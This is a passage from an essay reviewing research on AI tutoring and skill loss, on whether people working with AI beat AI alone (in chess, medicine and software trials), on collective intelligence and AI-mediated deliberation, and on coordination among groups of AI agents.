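Students did much better on the problems with the ordinary chatbot, but using it left them worse at solving such problems alone. Many had just asked it for the answer. They also didn't realise they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

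Students took the exam right after practice, so it measured what they gained from one session, not a lasting loss of skill. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which might prevent some of the harm but would also make copying its answers more tempting.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 trial from the AI company Anthropic, found a similar gap among adults. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is unpromising for people who plan to supervise AI-written code, since most of that job is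 finding errors.

Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts generally scored 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it scored below 40%. But each of these groups had only a few members. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used it.

Help from AI may also reduce how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people working alone did worse and gave up more often than those who had not used one. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to read, so lower persistence probably explains much of the drop in performance.

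Fewer studies have checked what people remember weeks later. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. This is better evidence of lasting harm than a same-day quiz, though it comes from one topic and a fairly small group.

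These trials mostly concern skills that people hadn't yet learned. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from Polish doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations the doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

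### Tutors that don't give the answer

The tutor version in Bastani and colleagues' trial avoided the loss. Teachers had supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to help for each problem, and the model was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The students who used it were far ahead during practice, but this did not measurably improve what they could do alone.

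An AI tutor can also help students learn more in less time. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested 194 physics students at Harvard. Every student learned one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor worked from solutions written by the instructors and asked students to try each step themselves before moving on. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than twice that in class, and the median student needed 49 minutes instead of 60. The students took the test soon after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial also can't show how much the restrictions on the tutor contributed.

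In a 2025 trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, Google and the education company Eedi tested whether such help carries over to new material. Pupils who got stuck on a mathematics problem chatted with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved 76% of the model's drafts with few or no changes. On the next topic, pupils who had received the model's help solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human alone. The companies were testing their own product, and the difference is small for a trial of this size.

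In all three tutoring trials, someone other than the student decided how much help the software gave. But students working alone can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

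## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

In the tutoring trials, researchers took the AI away to see what students had learned. To find out what a person still contributes, researchers have to compare people working with AI to the AI working alone.

A person working with an AI can do better than the person would alone without doing better than the AI would alone. A weak chess player, for example, can play better by copying a strong program's moves, but this can only match the program's play. Doing better than either would alone is called synergy, and it is harder. An employer who wants better work from existing staff may care only whether they do better with AI than without it, but the claim that augmentation could make AGI unnecessary depends on synergy.

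### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a machine and a person each answer the same 100 questions. The machine gets 80 right and the person gets 70. Whether they could do better together depends on how their errors overlap:

| | Person repeats all the machine's errors | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 56 |
| Only the machine right | 10 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 14 |
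| Both wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Score if the person always knows which answer is better | 80 | 94 |
| Score if the person picks the better answer 70% of the time | 77 | 83 |
| Score if the person tosses a coin | 75 | 75 |

If the person repeats all the machine's errors, the pair can't beat the machine, however good the person's judgment is. If the errors are independent, the person is right on 14 of the 20 questions the machine gets wrong. The pair's gain over the machine is then

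gain = machine errors the person corrects − correct machine answers the person overrules

If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 38 questions, and the machine is right on 24 of those. The pair does better than the machine alone only if the person picks the right answer on more than 63% of those 38 questions (24 ÷ 38).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The percentages of correct answers in two of them were:

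| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's in both tasks, people judging hotel reviews needed to choose the better answer in 69% of disagreements with the AI to match its accuracy, and they did so in about 60%. In the bird task, they needed to choose the better answer in 61% of disagreements to match their own accuracy without the AI, and they did so in about 86%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust an AI that does it.

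### Chess with a computer

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, wanted to try playing with a computer rather than against one. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In June 1998 he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both men allowed to consult a computer, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled much of his advantage. But because both players had a computer, the match couldn't show whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone.

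A 2005 freestyle chess tournament was a better test, because entrants could use any combination of people and computers. Two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. Their ratings were 1685 and 1381, while a grandmaster's is usually above 2500.

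Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three moves to consider, either from their own experience or because their engines (chess-playing programs) agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines of play, and they compared the most promising ones on more than one engine. They had also learned which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In a decisive game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every engine recommended the same pawn move. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his, and they won.

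Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "Weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a worse process. The winners were weak at ordinary chess but very good at using engines. One of them, Stephen, had tested ideas for the opening they used against Dobrov in hundreds of computer games. Among people who have played in tournaments both with and without engines, the two skills are unrelated or even negatively related.

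One tournament is also weak evidence for a general rule. A team using Hydra won the next tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of another freestyle tournament.

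A much larger comparison came from a tournament with 30 players in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported the results after 18 of its 29 rounds. Teams of people and computers had played 96 games against engines running alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That lead is worth about 40 rating points and is small enough that luck could explain it. The teams also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the games, and won 20 of their 24 victories with it. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

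Nickel, who directed the tournament, said people helped by steering games into promising types of position, comparing engines that disagreed, and deciding which lines deserved more computing time. But they also made operating mistakes and used up time on the clock, while an engine playing alone could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. In one game, a player had a winning queen move but chose another because several engines rated it a draw. His opponent had seen the win using a different engine. In Nickel's later tests, one popular engine took 80 minutes to rank the winning move first, and another took three minutes.

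By 2017, an engine playing alone had won a major freestyle tournament, with the best human-computer team in third place.

### Can anyone still improve on a chess engine?

People have the best chance of adding something to an engine's play in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think about a move for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship (2020–2022), describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by finding moves whose value engines could not calculate. In one earlier game, a book and the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. He found an alternative that led to a won endgame many moves later.

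Edwards thinks this has become far harder since engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions. He still sees some hope in slow manoeuvres behind fixed pawns, where a plan may take dozens of moves. In one drawn game in the championship, he spent 37 moves provoking his opponent into advancing one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

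Edwards became champion with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that player's games and the clerical error, the championship had one win in 120 games. By November 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

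These draws show that a person's contribution now almost never changes the outcome, even with days to think, but they don't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, so a slightly better player may have no way to win. Every entrant also has an engine, and no engine enters alone for comparison. In faster games the person also uses up time. Edwards warned in American Chess Magazine (2023) that players must not let their "human prejudices" lead them to choose inferior openings. Brooks's bet that a champion with a good tool would beat the machine was reasonable in 1994 but would be a poor one now.

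### A hundred experiments

Chess is only one, unusually well-defined task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched for every experiment published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 results. They compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

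On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pairs did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show synergy.

The average hides large differences between tasks and between partners:

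| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The losses came mainly from decision tasks, such as judging whether a review is fake. Tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, showed a gain, but it rests on only 34 results and could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is more reliable than the gain itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a few steps that need human insight with a lot of routine work, so the person and the AI can each do a different part. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person both answered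 the whole question, and the person then made the final decision.

Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The pairs showed clear synergy when the person was better than the AI, and clear losses when the AI was better. This makes synergy less likely in any task where AI keeps improving.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the better partner is chosen after the scores are known. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the pair then has to beat that lucky score. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where working together might help most. People outside the laboratory may also divide the work more sensibly than it was divided in the experiments.

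### Did newer AI change the result?

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers, much less capable than a current chatbot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, so teams may have been getting better.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies and did the calculations, and they will repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The October 2026 version combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results also included AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the most unusual experiments, the difference shrank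 to −0.20.

The loss looks larger than in the earlier review, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so it may not have grown. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the AI agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Because peer review takes time, many of these experiments must have used models that are already out of date. Still, both reviews found a loss, even though they covered largely separate sets of studies, mostly on different kinds of AI.

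### Doctors with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues found no clear improvement in diagnosis when doctors could use GPT-4, even though doctors have experience that a model lacks and a model can recall far more diseases. They gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

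The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had prepared careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. Even without the doctors, GPT-4 relied on human work, because someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

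In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to treat and manage patients. GPT-4 helped more here than it had with diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the combination outperformed doctors without it but did not achieve synergy.

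### Nineteen per cent slower

People working with AI may not even do better than people working alone. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

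The result applies to people working on code they already knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
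| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. And developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

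METR thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did in early 2025, but its data are only weak evidence of how much. AI users reported larger gains in a survey whose results METR (2026) published in May. They reported a median threefold gain in speed and said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running the trial that found a slowdown. The trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value, but its developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

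Neither trial tested AI alone on the tasks, so neither can show synergy. In early 2025, AI often couldn't have finished such work by itself, so a developer with AI could be slower than one without it and still be necessary to finish the work.

### Where agents still get help

AI agents can now do much longer tasks, but people often step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Interventions were more common in more complex tasks.

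OpenAI used another AI system to classify these tasks and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It counted the interventions but didn't rerun the tasks without people, so an agent might have finished some of them without help. An intervention could be anything from a correction that rescued the project to a researcher changing their mind about what they wanted. The figure shows that people were involved in most of the successes, but it doesn't measure how much they improved the results.

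Agents also completed a sizeable share of half-day tasks with no intervention. For those, the researcher contributed the request and perhaps a check at the end. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### What happens as the machine improves?

The arithmetic of the 100 questions shows why synergy gets harder. Suppose the person still gets 70% right, the errors remain independent and only the machine improves:

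| Machine alone | Best possible score together | How often the person must pick the better answer to match the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 63% |
| 90% | 97% | 79% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 89% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 98% |

When the machine is right 99% of the time, the person can add at most 0.7 percentage points to its accuracy. To add anything, they must almost never overrule a correct answer. Someone who gets 30% of the questions wrong is unlikely to judge disagreements that well. Even if they can, checking each answer may take so long that review becomes the bottleneck, as it did for the software company's engineers.

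This calculation is too pessimistic when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't have written a program may still notice that it crashes, and someone who couldn't have solved an equation can check the answer by substituting it back in. Even 0.7 percentage points may also be worth the effort when rare errors do serious harm.

A better division of work can avoid the problem of overruling. Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions are routine and 20 are unusual. The machine gets 95% of the routine ones right but only 60% of the unusual ones, and the person gets 80% of both:

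machine alone: 76 + 12 = 88

person alone: 64 + 16 = 80

machine on routine questions, person on unusual ones: 76 + 16 = 92

The person and the AI together do better than either alone, even though neither checks the other's answers, and the person handles 20 questions instead of 100. But someone has to recognise the unusual questions beforehand, and the advantage disappears once the AI also gets more than 80% of those right.

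Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments, the true effect could easily be negative. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work. This is a correlation, and the division may not have caused the better results, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

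People may also get better at judging when to overrule an AI if they get feedback on how their choices turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that most experiments never told people whether they had been right. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the pairs tended to show synergy. Explanations without feedback were associated with losses, perhaps because a convincing explanation makes a wrong answer harder to reject. The evidence is tentative, but feedback is easy to add in any job where the right answer eventually becomes known.

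People can also contribute facts that the machine doesn't have. The tenant in the last section knew that a plumber had come on Tuesday, which even a better model wouldn't have known. People can't add facts this way in chess, because the program starts with the whole board and the aim of the game. But a doctor can ask the patient another question, and a developer can find out what the customer wanted. People can contribute in this way without being better than the machine at the task, until the machine can get the same facts itself.

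## Can networks of people exceed the limits of their members?

A thousand people know far more between them than any one of them does, and they can all think at once. A large enough group might therefore rival a superhuman mind even if none of its members thinks any faster. Vinge wanted designers of groupware, the software that teams share, to treat a team as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early discussion network, and thought computer systems would collapse under their own complexity without the advice their administrators found there. *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 1995) describes tools for group work, such as shared screens and documents in which anyone can link to any passage. Engelbart hoped that networks of organisations would use them to get better at improving themselves.

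Vinge also gave a reason for doubt in his essay when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever produce a human insight. Adding more minds may have the same limit as speeding one up, in which case a group would have more ordinary thoughts but no better ones.

### What a group gains

A group can search in parallel. If 100 people each try different keys in identical locks, they find the right key up to 100 times sooner than one person would. A group also knows more. If one person in 100 has seen a certain problem, a random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including such a person, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance.

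Individual errors can also cancel out. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton reported that the middle one of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was within 1% of the true figure. If each person's guess has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation ρ, then

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For guesses that are typically wrong by 10 kilograms, this gives:

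| People | Error if guesses are independent | Error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 10 | 3.2 kg | 5.3 kg |
| 100 | 1.0 kg | 4.6 kg |
| 1,000 | 0.3 kg | 4.5 kg |

If people have even a mild tendency to make the same mistakes, most of the benefit of expanding a crowd beyond ten disappears. People who read the same newspapers or hear each other's guesses before making their own are likely to share mistakes.

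### What coordination costs

Guessers at a fair don't need to talk to each other, but members of a team usually do. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 people have 10 possible links and 50 have 1,225. Each link runs at the speed of speech or text. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague:

useful hours = n × (40 − 0.5 × (n − 1))

| People | Links | Useful hours per week |
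|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 775 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 |

Beyond about 40 people, each newcomer reduces the total. At 80, the whole team gets as much done as one person working alone.

Group messages replace the meetings but still take up attention. An average typist needs four minutes to write a 200-word message. If each of 50 people sends one a day to everyone else, each person has 9,800 words to read, which takes about 41 minutes. With 1,000 people, the reading would take 14 hours a day.

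Organisations avoid most of this communication burden by not connecting everyone directly. A hierarchy of 50 people needs only 49 links, but most people then receive news through someone else's summary.

Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) gave the best-known warning about this overhead: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Suppose four programmers have five weeks of work left, and four more join them. If training the newcomers takes half of the original programmers' time for four weeks, the team completes only 8 of the 20 person-weeks of work. All eight then need a week and a half for the remaining 12, so they finish half a week later than the original four would have.

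How much a group can gain depends on how easily its work can be divided into independent parts. Fifty people can proofread fifty chapters in about the time one person needs for one chapter. But if they are writing a novel in which each chapter depends on the one before it, only one of them can write at a time.

### Fifty thousand players against Kasparov

In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess online against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to choose each move and played the one with the most votes. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, brought together the best analysis from a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put as much effort into a game.

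The World team played far better against Kasparov than its typical member could have. Voting alone probably doesn't explain this, because in 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd that voted on its moves but had only minutes for each, which left little time for discussion. The comparison is rough, since the opponents and the crowds were different. Many of Kasparov's opponents also used chess programs, so the game wasn't a test of human minds alone.

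The team's weakness was that it relied on a few people to sort the analysis. On move 58, Krush's recommendation didn't reach the voters in time. They chose a different move, and the team resigned soon afterwards. Adding players couldn't make the team faster, because the World made only one move per day, and a choice among about 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits.

### Mathematics in public

The mathematician Timothy Gowers began the first Polymath project in 2009 by inviting anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem by commenting on his blog. The theorem concerns patterns that must appear in large many-dimensional grids. In *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen reported that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, by which time they had probably solved the central problem. Although the project was open to anyone, it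 drew only as many contributors as a large seminar. Their comments came to 170,000 words, which would take 12 hours to read at the ordinary speed for non-fiction, and mathematics takes longer to read.

A later project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The proof had several parts that people could improve separately, and within months the group had cut the number to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that brought it down to 600. The group adopted his idea and reached 246.

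Another project, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, stalled without a proof. Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a simplification the group had found and new work by two other mathematicians. In these cases the groups were very good at improving arguments with separate parts, but some of the decisive new ideas came from one or two people.

### Are some groups cleverer than others?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted this factor only weakly (a correlation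 of 0.15). Members' skill at reading emotions in photographs of eyes predicted it somewhat better (0.26), and groups did worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Other researchers dispute this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued in 2017 that the data gave little support for a general factor and that low effort on some tasks could have produced the pattern. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which members' own IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley and several colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill.

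Whoever is right, the factor compares groups with each other. A group can score high and still do worse than its best member would alone, so these studies can't show that networks exceed the limits of their members.

### Forecasts without a meeting

Combining forecasts avoids most of the cost of coordination, because each person sends only a number. Suppose three people each begin by thinking an event is as likely as not, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The simple average is 70%. But if the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

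(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7 to 1, or 93%

If three people each give an event a 70% chance based on different evidence, the combined forecast should be more confident than any of theirs. But if they all read the same article, 70% is right. Whoever combines the forecasts can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, so they have to know or estimate how much the evidence overlaps.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used this idea in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its software gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the average further from 50%. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that the project beat the combined forecast of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Discussion also helped. In the first year, people working in teams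 were 23% more accurate than people working alone. These results are strong evidence that a well-run group can do better than most of its members, but they apply to questions whose answer is a single number that eventually becomes known.

### An AI in the middle

Most group decisions require people to exchange reasons too. An AI model can read what everyone has written in seconds and send back a short summary. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a system with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

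1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the software uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants rank the best statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
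4. The system revises the statement, and they vote again.

In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, so the result doesn't show that the machine can beat professionals. Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of people for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. Groups seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

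A group can agree on a wrong answer, and the machine doesn't check facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each person's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to combine what its members knew.

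Without help, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, about the same as if each group had picked at random. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% did. The facilitator didn't know the ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against agreements that came too fast. It worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Part of the gain may come from persuading people to agree, because success required a unanimous vote and groups with a facilitator were unanimous much more often.

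Even so, the groups left most of their knowledge unused. Each group's members had six private ratings of the best candidate between them, but groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7, and those with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Anyone with the full list could have identified the best candidate by counting.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit when groups of three divided real money among charities. Across two studies with 879 people, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. The task may explain the difference. The hiring groups were missing facts, but people can know all the facts about two charities and still prefer different ones. Participants liked having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the same people dominated as before. The facilitators also shifted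 some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Who checks the summary?

With five people, anyone can check a group statement by reading the other four opinions, which takes about a minute. With 1,000 people, reading the other opinions would take four and a half hours. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, and one of that length takes half a minute to read. Reading only the statement saves nearly all of that time, but readers can't tell what it leaves out. Whoever designs the summariser then largely decides which opinions matter. Vinge warned in 1993 that in politics, groupware would simply enforce the power of the people who made its rules. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly argue that the training data, the goal and the method of counting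 votes all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge this problem. They point out that a statement covering 1,000 opinions might be bland or include opinions that nobody holds, and that the experiments went no further than groups of five. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. A participant could check their own branch by reading nine opinions, nine table statements and nine cluster statements:

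(9 × 65) + (9 × 126) + (9 × 126) = 2,853 words, or about 12 minutes

This would make checking practical, though nobody has yet shown that it works. It could also lose views that are common but scattered. If one person at each of the 100 tables holds the same unusual opinion, every table might leave it out, and people at the next level would never learn that 100 people shared it.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to write their opinions and read the result, however good the mediator is. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This removes the limit of human attention by removing people from most of the discussion, so by the test of taking the person away, it is closer to automation than to augmentation. Using AI may also put some people off taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing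 to join a deliberation if AI would help run it.

### Do AI agents coordinate better?

Groups of AI agents avoid several of these problems. A copy of an agent starts with all the information the original had, and an agent can read 9,800 words of messages in seconds. If slow communication were the main obstacle to group intelligence, agents should work together almost perfectly.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 tasks that one agent could usually solve with all the information. Two copies of the same model then each received half of the information and could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. The weakest models lost about half of their success rate, and the strongest lost less but still did worse than a single agent with all the information. In failed conversations, agents tended to make up facts, neglect to ask each other questions, fail to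 combine the two halves, or accept an answer without reworking it. Instructions aimed at these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss.

Larger groups do worse on problems that can't be split into independent parts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among up to 100 agents. On tasks such as finding the largest number, where each agent can report one result, success stayed above 40% even with 100 agents. On tasks such as sorting a list, where any agent may need data from any other, success fell to zero with 50 or more. The agents exchanged plenty of messages and often had enough information, but failed to combine it correctly.

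Other experiments show a pattern much like Brooks's law. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), increasing a group from 10 to 20 agents generally raised the total output of capable models, but the efficiency of GPT-5-mini agents fell from 95.1% to 30.3%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that adding agents under a coordinator helped with structured financial analysis, while agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent at planning a sequence of steps. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks that one agent already got right more than 45% of the time.

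Most of these tests used models from 2025, and Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lose less, so current agents may coordinate better. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which limits how much their errors can cancel out.

When the data fit in one AI agent's working context, that agent can read everything, so no group is needed. People don't have this option. Members of a hiring committee can't merge their memories, but they could paste the facts from their notes into one chatbot and let it combine them and count the ratings.

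## Could augmentation still precede AGI or take its place?

When a hiring committee gives its notes to a chatbot, its members still supply the facts and decide what makes a good candidate. How long people keep such a role depends partly on whether AI improves faster than intelligence augmentation does.

### AI and implants move at different speeds

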